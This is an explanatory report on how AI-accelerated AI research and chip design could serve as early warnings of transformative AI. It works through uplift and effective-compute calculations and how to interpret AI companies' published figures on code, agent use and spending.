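# AI-accelerated research and chip design as early warnings of transformative AI

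## What these early warnings are meant to detect

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. This is a high bar. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra recounted that the industrial revolution raised growth in the leading economies from well under 1% a year to about 2%, and that electricity, television and the internet did not visibly raise it further. The more familiar term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), no longer implies any particular consequence. Cotra described sitting on a panel where about seven in ten people expected AI that could do everything humans can do by 2030, and eight in ten expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. People who hold both beliefs probably have a rather mild idea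 of what AI that "could do everything humans can do" would be.

Informed people disagree about how much AI will speed up economic growth. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, put the range at anything from an extra 0.3 percentage points of annual growth to an economy growing by 1,000% a year or more at its peak. Years of argument have not narrowed it much, so some forecasters now look for evidence that would arrive before the transformation does. One place they could find it is AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Unlike faster legal work, faster AI R&D brings forward every later AI system, along with whatever those systems go on to do.

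A leading indicator is something observable that changes before an event, and a lagging indicator changes after it. Town planners who want to know whether the population is growing can track building permits, which rise a year or two before families move in, or school enrolment, which rises after they arrive. Permits give planners time to add a classroom, although some developers who get permits never build. Enrolment is hard to dispute but rises too late to help with planning.

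Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the event it is meant to warn of. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. It classes benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as leading indicators of automated AI R&D, because a model has an ability before anyone puts it to work, and evidence of what AI does inside companies as trailing. That is right for the automation of AI R&D, but the evidence from inside companies may still come before AI transforms the wider economy. Workshop participants disagreed about how long before. Some thought it obvious that AI able to do AI R&D would be good at most other things too. Others expected it to need costly new data, and slow trial and error, in each new field, such as medicine or manufacturing. A warning from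 inside the AI companies could leave governments time to act if the second group is right, but might leave very little if the first is. Cotra talks of perhaps six, twelve or eighteen months in which to shift AI labour from building stronger AI to protecting people from it.

### Three loops

AI can speed up its own progress by improving any of the things that go into making AI. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought distinguish three such feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which Cotra recommends.

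In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, model designs and data, and the resulting model finds further improvements. The loop uses existing chips, so each cycle takes only the weeks or months needed for experiments and the next training run. Hardly anyone outside the company developing the model can observe this process.

In the chip-design loop, AI designs chips that deliver more computing for the same money or electricity, and those chips train and run better AI. Each cycle takes a year or more, because factories still have to make the new chips and data centres have to install them. The design team sees any speed-up first, and outsiders can test the chips once they ship.

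In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, their equipment and the power supply for the finished chips. Each cycle takes years with present construction methods, and almost anyone can observe it because factories and power stations are hard to hide.

The feedback loop that can run fastest is therefore also the hardest to observe. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the first systems able to do all of AI R&D could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even on a fixed stock of chips. Most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware, which would reveal nothing unusual. Toner and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which AI research accelerates greatly in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating in the outside world. Sam McCandlish,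 a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, acknowledged in a November 2026 post that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. The post appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Adding the loops together

Better software and more chips both produce better models. Effective compute combines the two in one quantity, which is training compute (the computing power used to train a model) multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods.

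Suppose a company triples its training compute over sixteen months. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, efficiency rises fourfold in sixteen months, so effective compute rises 3 × 4 = 12 times. The new model should be about as good as one trained with the old methods on twelve times the compute. If AI assistance cuts the doubling time to four months, efficiency rises sixteenfold over the same period, and effective compute rises 3 × 16 = 48 times with the same number of chips. The software loop raises the efficiency term in this calculation, and the two chip loops raise the compute term.

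Epoch AI's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time ran from five to fourteen months, so the gain over sixteen months could be anywhere from about twofold to ninefold. A moderate speed-up could go unnoticed within that range. Some of the most valuable advances are also hard to measure this way. Training models on human feedback turned systems that merely continued a text into usable assistants, but it is not obvious how much compute that was equivalent to. Forethought suspects that such gains, where models do new things or do old things better, may have mattered more than efficiency.

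### From Good's argument to a list of things to watch

The underlying idea is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though many accounts date it to 1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this proviso in their discussion of the ethics in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

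Good's argument does not establish how much better each machine would be than the last, or how long each would take to build. If the difficulty of finding improvements rises fast enough, the sequence slows down instead of exploding. The argument also gives forecasters no date and no signs to watch for in the meantime. Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, according to the forecast-tracking website Boys Who Cried AI.

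AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, though they are not ultraintelligent in Good's sense. The loop can therefore begin gradually, and its early stages may produce observable signs. Cotra's list tries to identify which signs count. She recorded the interview in October 2025, when she was an adviser at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and has since joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. She gives most weight to an observed speedup in the rate at which researchers inside AI companies make discoveries, which she calls a "very late but also very clear signal".

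Two other items on the list should move sooner. One is the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a company's shared code) that AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. Executives like to announce how much code AI writes, but as long as a person has to read each change, that person's reading speed limits the pace. The other is how much authority companies give AI over higher-level decisions, including management and approval. Cotra reasons in both cases that very fast progress would require AI to do most of the approving as well as most of the work, so the amount of human checking that remains roughly limits how fast progress can be.

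She would also like randomised trials, in which some teams get a new AI tool before others, and similar measurements across chip design, chip manufacturing and chipmaking equipment. She gives benchmarks less weight because models reach the top of each one and researchers replace it with a harder one, and because companies tend to publish scores when they release a product, which may be long after they began using the model themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) later proposed a longer set of measures, including how researchers spend their time, how research spending divides between people and machines, and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. It found no single measure that tracks automation perfectly and advises reading several together.

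Some of this evidence now exists. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

### The milestones, in rough order

Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI R&D as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. Together with Cotra's list and companies' own goals, this ladder gives an approximate order for software.

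1. AI writes most of the code. Anthropic has passed this point: Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that went into its codebase.
2. AI also reviews most of the code, and many changes go in without a person reading them closely.
3. AI completes research tasks that a person has clearly specified and still directs, some of them large enough to keep an experienced researcher busy for several days. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company calls such a system an automated research intern and announced that it had built one.
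4. AI does the work of a researcher, from proposing experiments to interpreting them, while people supervise. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
5. AI decides which research to pursue and how to divide up the compute. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its coding agents produced in August 2026.
6. AI designs and builds its own successors with little human input.

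Companies and journalists often reserve the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for the final step, and Scientific American explained Anthropic's use of it that way in June 2026. In the broader sense, the phrase covers any AI that helps develop more capable AI, which then helps more. Recursive self-improvement in that sense began at one of the early steps. A headline announcing that recursive self-improvement has begun could refer to either sense.

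Chip design has its own ladder of tasks. At the bottom, AI places components, deciding where the blocks of circuitry sit on the silicon. Higher up, it writes the code that describes the circuits and checks it for errors, and then it designs a complete block. At the top, it takes a whole chip from a written specification to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Toner and colleagues put all of chip design on their lowest rung, next to coding. That seems right for placing components but less right for designing a whole chip, which requires guessing what kinds of AI model the chip will run several years later and so is closer to strategy.

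The levels of automation are not evenly spaced, and there may be little data on the higher ones until shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly AI moves through the lower levels. This works only if the tasks at the higher levels are similar to those at the lower ones. Some people who expect slow progress think that AI has so far taken over tasks that are unusually easy to specify and check. If they are right, rapid progress through the lower levels would soon stall.

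### What a judge has to ask

The warning concerns how fast AI is improving, but every milestone on these ladders describes what AI does. Inferring the rate of improvement from a milestone requires answering four questions.

A company chooses what to count and when to publish, so to judge whether a reported AI speedup in research or chip design is real, an outsider needs to know who measured it and whether anyone could check the measurement.

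Programmers and chip designers have been handing work to software for decades, and AI was improving quickly before it could do any research. A claim that progress has accelerated must therefore compare the present rate with an earlier one.

These early warnings are meant to detect whether AI is raising the rate of research progress. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. However, they also had much more compute, and more experiments do not necessarily lead to more discoveries.

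Automating one stage of research can produce a single jump, after which progress returns to its old pace. A company that doubles its pace for half a year and then falls back is six months ahead of where it would have been, and it stays six months ahead. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement must speed up research enough to more than offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

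## How to tell an acceleration from an ordinary tool improvement

Better tools have sped up AI research before. Compilers spared programmers from writing machine instructions. Automatic differentiation automated the calculus that researchers once did by hand for each new kind of model, and shared software libraries let a student build in an afternoon what used to take a specialist months. A sceptic can fairly say that AI coding assistants are the next such tools, and that the historical trend in AI progress already includes the effect of tools like these.

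The trend even includes some feedback from AI to AI research. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* tracked how much compute it took to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model from 2012, and pointed out that each gain in efficiency speeds up later research by letting researchers run more experiments for the same money. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that "recursive self-improvement", taken broadly, describes almost every technology in history. In a short METR note of the same title (2026), two of them explain that they stopped using the term in any technical sense and ask how strong the feedback is.

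New tools may be part of what keeps progress steady. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort because good ideas get harder to find. A tool that makes researchers 20% more productive may only offset this, leaving the trend unchanged. AI counts as a warning only if it causes an acceleration, meaning that AI capabilities improve faster than the baseline, which is their rate of improvement in a stated earlier period.

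### From a faster task to faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of the week coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. Everything else takes as long as before, so a week's work now takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of a week. The researcher's uplift, or how many times as much work they get done with AI as without it, is 1 / 0.64 = 1.56. Even instant coding would raise it only to 1 / 0.6 = 1.67.

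Researchers also need compute for experiments. Economists often model output from two inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, both powers are 0.5. Labour has grown 1.56-fold and compute has not changed, so research output is √1.56 = 1.25 times what it was. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute, is now 1.25 times as fast.

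Effective compute grows through better methods and more training compute. Suppose each supplies half of the growth, and a tenfold speed-up in one task makes methods improve 1.25 times as fast. Overall progress then runs at 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.125 times its old pace. This 12.5% acceleration adds six or seven weeks' worth of progress a year.

"Half" is a round number, but the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect allow a rough check. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency run from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold, for the whole training process. Effective compute is the product of the two, so each one's share of the growth is proportional to the logarithm of its yearly growth factor. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency supplies 21% of the growth in effective compute when it improves 1.5-fold,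 42% when it improves threefold, and 60% when it improves tenfold. The 12.5% in the example could then be between about 5% and 15%.

### What a doubling requires

METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, follows the same chain in reverse and asks how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to have caused a doubling.

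If algorithmic progress supplies half of the growth, it has to run three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. If it supplies two thirds, it has to run 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times.

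That would be enough to start a doubling but not to sustain it. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the necessary uplift is about 10 after several months, though she calls the number very uncertain.

The uplift in this calculation is an increase in each researcher's speed. Cotra imagines a researcher who thinks, reads and types ten times faster, living through ten days while one day passes outside. Hiring nine colleagues would not have the same effect, because they would have to divide up the work and some of it has to happen in sequence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests interpreting a claim of fourfold productivity in the same way, to mean that the company would be indifferent between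 having its present AI tools and having technical staff who could somehow work four hours in every hour. The distinction between faster researchers and more researchers will matter even more if AI systems become researchers themselves. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page warns that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.

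A speed-up of this size is also evidence about which tasks AI is helping with. If the mix of tasks stays fixed, AI must speed up at least three quarters of the job to produce an uplift of 4, and at least eight ninths to produce an uplift of 9. Faster coding alone falls far short of either. Anyone who claims that AI has doubled overall progress while helping mainly with code needs to explain how both can be true.

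Cotra notes that her figure of 10 is close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls, but the match gives her figure little support. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount.

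### When one input cannot replace another

All of these numbers depend on how well one input can substitute for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the scarcer input limits output, as when a delivery company with ten drivers and five vans gains nothing from an eleventh driver. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1, and above 1 either input can readily replace the other.

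For AI research, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the general case as

output = [γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and γ is the weight on compute. With equal weights and the same amount of compute as before, the formula gives these speeds for algorithmic progress, relative to the old pace:

| How well labour replaces compute | Labour 1.56× faster | Labour 10× faster | Labour infinitely fast |
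|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 1.22 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 1.25 | 3.16 | no limit |
| Well (σ = 2) | 1.27 | 4.33 | no limit |

The last three rows are almost the same when uplift is small but differ enormously at a tenfold uplift. So nobody could have learned much about which row is right from the years when AI helped only a little, yet the answer matters most when the warning would be most serious.

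In the second row, algorithmic progress can never more than double, however fast the researchers become, so Cotra's central estimate of 2.5 to 3 times would be impossible. If AI has doubled overall progress at Anthropic, compute and labour probably substitute for each other more easily than that row assumes, unless the company's experiment compute also began to grow faster. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that does not rule out faster growth in experiment compute.

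There is little direct evidence on σ. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the extreme assumption, partly for simplicity, that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, so faster researchers add nothing. Similarly, most of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit, and one said that there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

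The field's history is a reason to doubt that limited compute makes extra research labour useless. A few years ago AI companies had a small fraction of their present compute, and extra researchers were surely still useful. It would be odd if labour stopped mattering once there was far more compute. But the models have grown too, and experiments may have to be large to produce results that apply to large models. Nobody has published data that would settle how fast the need for experiment compute grows.

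The same question arises within a researcher's week. The uplift of 1.56 applies if the researcher does coding and everything else in fixed proportions (σ = 0). But a researcher who can code ten times faster may adapt by trying ten versions of an idea instead of spending two days working out which one is best. With Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), the same tool gives an uplift of 10^0.4 = 2.51, which the rest of the chain turns into a 29% acceleration instead of 12.5%.

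The contributions of algorithms and training compute may not be separable either. Adding them assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 in small experiments and could account for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, while an earlier estimate had found a 22,000-fold gain. Much of the difference seems to come from methods that work better at larger scale. In one of the paper's comparisons, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Some of the progress that looks like the result of many new methods therefore came from companies training larger models with a few good ones. AI that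 invents methods faster would not speed up that part of the trend unless training compute also grew faster.

### What eight times more code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argued in July that this figure is surprisingly hard to reconcile with an uplift below 2.

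Suppose that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, that AI helps only with coding, and that researchers now produce eight times as much code. With Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), uplift is the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of time, or 8^0.5 = 2.83. Other values of σ give similar answers because researchers choose how to divide their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work (σ = 0.5), they would spend less of their time coding as it got faster. Eight times as much code would then mean that coding had become 23 times faster and took up only 17% of their time. They would use the time saved for their other work, and the uplift would be 2.75. If code is a good substitute (σ = 2), they would spend 83% of their time coding, at 4.8 times the old speed, and the uplift would be 2.91.

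The reported figure is impossible at σ = 0, because code and other work would have to grow in step. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double their other work by giving it the whole week, so code output could at most double too. Kwa concludes that coding and the rest of research are not strict complements. But a reader who is sure that the rest of the job is a tight bottleneck will instead conclude that researchers are writing a lot of code that does not help them much.

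The assumption about how much of the time coding took before AI matters more than σ. The assumed share, half, is roughly the median of the answers Kwa got from asking people. If coding took a third of the time, the uplift is 8^(1/3) = 2, and any smaller share gives an uplift below 2. Allowing for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code lowers Kwa's range to 2.33–2.66.

Kwa takes three objections seriously.

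- **AI may use more lines to do the same thing.** In METR's early-2025 randomised trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 turns eightfold into 4.4-fold, and uplift into 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa replies that code per person more than tripled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when AI was already writing most of it, so wordiness cannot explain much of the later rise.
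- **Much of the new code may be barely useful.** Kwa's colleagues have built a diagram of every dependency between the tasks in a project, and redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. They would never have done this by hand. Epoch AI offers some evidence against the idea that all the growth is like this. On the code for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort changes rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year.
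- **Researchers may not spend their time well.** Coding with AI is fun. In the same trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, although they had less experience with the tools than Anthropic's staff have now.

Kwa thinks an uplift below 2 would require a very large effect from at least one of these. That isn't settled, because moderate effects can combine. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of it has almost no value, the eightfold increase is really about 2.7-fold, and the uplift is 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, whose central estimate is 2.5.

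Through the rest of the chain, an uplift of 1.6 produces a 14% acceleration and an uplift of 2.83 produces 34%. Both are well below the doubling METR found by October. AI may have helped with much more than code, uplift may have risen a lot since the spring, or something other than AI may have contributed.

Kwa expects a doubling at an uplift of about 3.5 and Cotra at 4 to 9, mostly because they mean different things by a doubling. Kwa asks when R&D would go twice as fast, using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, that the speed of R&D is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Cotra asks when capabilities would improve twice as fast, and part of that improvement comes from growth in training compute, regardless of what the researchers do. If methods supply half of capability growth, doubling the speed of R&D would make capabilities improve 1.5 times as fast.

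### Turning a one-off gain into days

Some claims concern a single improvement that AI found, such as the 1% cut in Gemini's training time that Google DeepMind credited to its coding agent AlphaEvolve in 2025. A natural way to judge the size of such a gain is to ask how long ordinary progress would have taken to deliver it:

days = 365 × ln(1 + gain) / ln(yearly improvement factor)

If efficiency triples each year, a 1% gain equals 3.3 days of progress. Cunningham and colleagues still use that rate in their own calculation, and it is close to the older estimate of a doubling every eight months. The newest estimate they list, from Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), is about tenfold a year once training after the initial pretraining stage is included, which makes a 1% gain equal to 1.6 days. Ho's 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, or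 from about five days to just under one, and he says his best guess might be different tomorrow.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher figure, but it measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Catching up can take less compute than getting there first, partly because a new model can learn from the outputs of an older one. Ho's figure, with its wide interval, is therefore the better measure of progress at the frontier.

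A gain of this kind puts a company a few days ahead but doesn't speed up later progress. To make algorithmic progress 25% faster when efficiency already triples each year, AI would have to find about 28 separate 1% gains every year, beyond what people would have found without it. If efficiency already grew tenfold each year, AI would have to find about 58.

Larger gains can run out as well. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a company's kernels use half of what the chips can do, perfect kernels would double efficiency. That equals four to eight months of ordinary progress, depending on which yearly rate is right, and it can happen only once. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary gain a "growth spurt". A spurt can also end because another part of the work has not improved. If two stages of training each use half of the compute and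 AI cuts one stage's compute to almost nothing, the total only halves, and any further gain has to come from the other stage.

### Four tests

1. **Has the rate changed, or only the level?** One model above the trend line could be either a jump or the start of a steeper slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* handles this by fitting several different curves to the same scores. One version gives reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, a separate line that can start higher, rise faster, or both. A claim of acceleration needs enough models after the change to estimate the new slope.

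2. **Does the figure describe the whole process or one step?** A speed-up in coding, in a researcher's overall work, in algorithmic progress and in capabilities are four different quantities, and in the first example they were 10, 1.56, 1.25 and 1.125. A claim that does not specify which one it means could be off by almost a factor of nine.

3. **What would have happened without AI?** METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, according to Infobae, and warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If 80% refers to the extra pace, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI's help. OpenAI shows how different the answer can be elsewhere. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base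 model predicts text it has not seen. Loss fell steeply in 2026, but the company put this down mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports. A graph of the results alone could not have distinguished these two cases.

4. **Do the gains recur with each new model?** It helps to know where the gains come from. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result is cheap, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where it is expensive, as in designing a new architecture. A succession of models that all speed up kernels will soon have little left to find. If later models start to produce better architectures and training data as well, the acceleration has a much better chance of lasting.

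## How to read AI companies' figures on code, agents and spending

Outsiders who want to apply these tests must rely mostly on numbers that AI companies choose to publish. In a November 2026 report, OpenAI divided AI research into inputs (coding agents, data, people and compute), the process that turns them into better models, and outputs (the improvements in the models). Most published figures measure inputs or steps in the process, such as lines of code, hours of running time or dollars spent. These can grow many times over without the models improving any faster.

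### Lines of code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is the source of the best-known figures. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared codebase in May, up from the low single digits before Claude Code, the company's coding agent, launched in February 2025. Executives have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is, if anything, too low, because Anthropic's attribution system misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include files that other software generates automatically.

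AI can write 80% of a company's code without anyone working faster. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If Claude now writes 80 of those 100, its share is 80% and output has not changed. If the engineer still writes 100 and Claude adds 400, its share is also 80%, but output has grown fivefold. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected a different misreading in a viral post, which mistook 80% of the code for 80% of the engineers.

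Claude's 80% share of merged code fits only loosely with the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer. If engineers now merge 800 lines for every 100 before, an 80% share for Claude leaves 160 lines from other sources, more than the old total. Engineers are surely not typing more than before, and one said they hadn't written any code in about five months. The gaps in attribution are probably large, and Claude's true share is probably closer to 90%.

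The baseline also needs checking, because the introduction to Anthropic's article compares the present with 2021–2025, while the body compares it with 2024. Code per engineer was flat through 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so eight times the 2021–2025 average would be a bigger increase than eight times the 2024 level.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, citing the same flood of low-value code that worries Kwa's critics. Some of the extra work is useful. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would not have spent four years of an engineer's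 time on these fixes, so they were presumably worth much less than that to the company.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By that estimate, anyone who read the "eight times" figure for code as a measure of research speed would have overstated the speedup at least fourfold.

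Merged code is still a better measure than written code, because a change has to pass a check before it is merged. That protection depends on the check staying equally strict. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. A company that let such a reviewer replace people would immediately merge more code, whether or not the code was good. So a count of merged code should come with a count of the defects that surface later. Chan and colleagues, writing for the research organisation GovAI, propose tracking these defects by how closely people supervised the work.

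Google's corresponding figure is 50% of new code, which Chan and colleagues take from a 2026 disclosure by its parent company, Alphabet. It covers all of Google, where most programmers work on products other than AI models, so it is weak evidence about AI R&D. It also doesn't mean that Google is behind Anthropic, since the two companies count different code in different ways. The 1% cut in Gemini's training time that Google DeepMind credited to AlphaEvolve is a much smaller number but better evidence, because it measures a result.

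### Tests with a fixed task

Anthropic gives each new model the same piece of code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

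Because the task never changes, staff can't raise the score by choosing easier work, and the comparison between models is fair. The score means little by itself because it depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. Code that experts have already tuned for a large training run might have room for at most a twofold gain, however good the model. The test does show that in eleven months Claude went from achieving slightly less than a skilled person does in a working day to achieving far more, on a task with a clear goal and a quick way to check the result.

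Two other Anthropic tests come closer to measuring research judgement. In one, the company found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's choice with the researcher's. It rated the model's choice better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

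Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had gone wrong. On 127 other moments, when the person's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a researcher went wrong in a tenth of decisions and chose well in the rest, Claude would have the better suggestion about 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% = 24% of the time. The improvement between models is real evidence, but it would be badly misleading to report that Claude chooses better than researchers in 64% of cases.

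In the other test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed every experiment, but their method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The result is impressive, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and much of research consists of working out what to score.

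### Agents' hours and dollars

OpenAI counts its coding agents' running time in eight-hour agent-workdays. In its September report, OpenAI said that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August, up from less than one before June. By October, usage was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the May level, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

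These two numbers have different denominators. Agents also work on weekends, so at 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, a researcher's agents do about 40 a week, or 8 for each day of a five-day working week. The increase since August may therefore have been about 2.6-fold, not the 1.8-fold a direct comparison gives.

Neither number means that each researcher has gained several colleagues. An agent can run all night, so 5.7 agent-workdays is the same as 1.9 agents running around the clock. Two agents that each watch a training run for 24 hours would slightly exceed it. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast, the same work would take half as many agent-workdays, so the count would fall even though the agents had improved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic has about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. That count is even harder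 to interpret, because it doesn't come with the amount of work each agent completes.

OpenAI's spending figures have risen at least as steeply.

| Daily agent use per researcher, at list prices | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000. This figure is based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, not what it pays to run its own models, so it rises if staff switch to a model with a higher list price, even for the same work. It would be strong evidence of value if a team had to pay that amount from its own budget, but if agents cost the team nothing, its members will use them for any task worth the effort of typing a request. "Researcher" here means everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects.

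Growth factors are the least informative way to present such data. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the typical research employee's agent output has risen 124-fold since December. The median researcher hardly used agents at the start of the year, so that number mostly reflects the low starting point.

OpenAI also sells the product whose use it is counting, so it has a commercial interest in publishing figures that show heavy use. That is no reason to think the 3.1 figure is false, but OpenAI did reuse it in *the work now within reach*, an essay about how customers will find more work worth paying for as models improve.

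A survey in the November report gives a better idea of what this use is worth. OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. People who would only just accept losing 40% of their team must think that the remaining 60% with agents can do as much as the whole team without agents, which implies an uplift of 1 / 0.6 = 1.67. If output is a Cobb-Douglas function of labour and compute with equal weights, the compute answer implies an uplift of 1 / 0.7 = 1.43.

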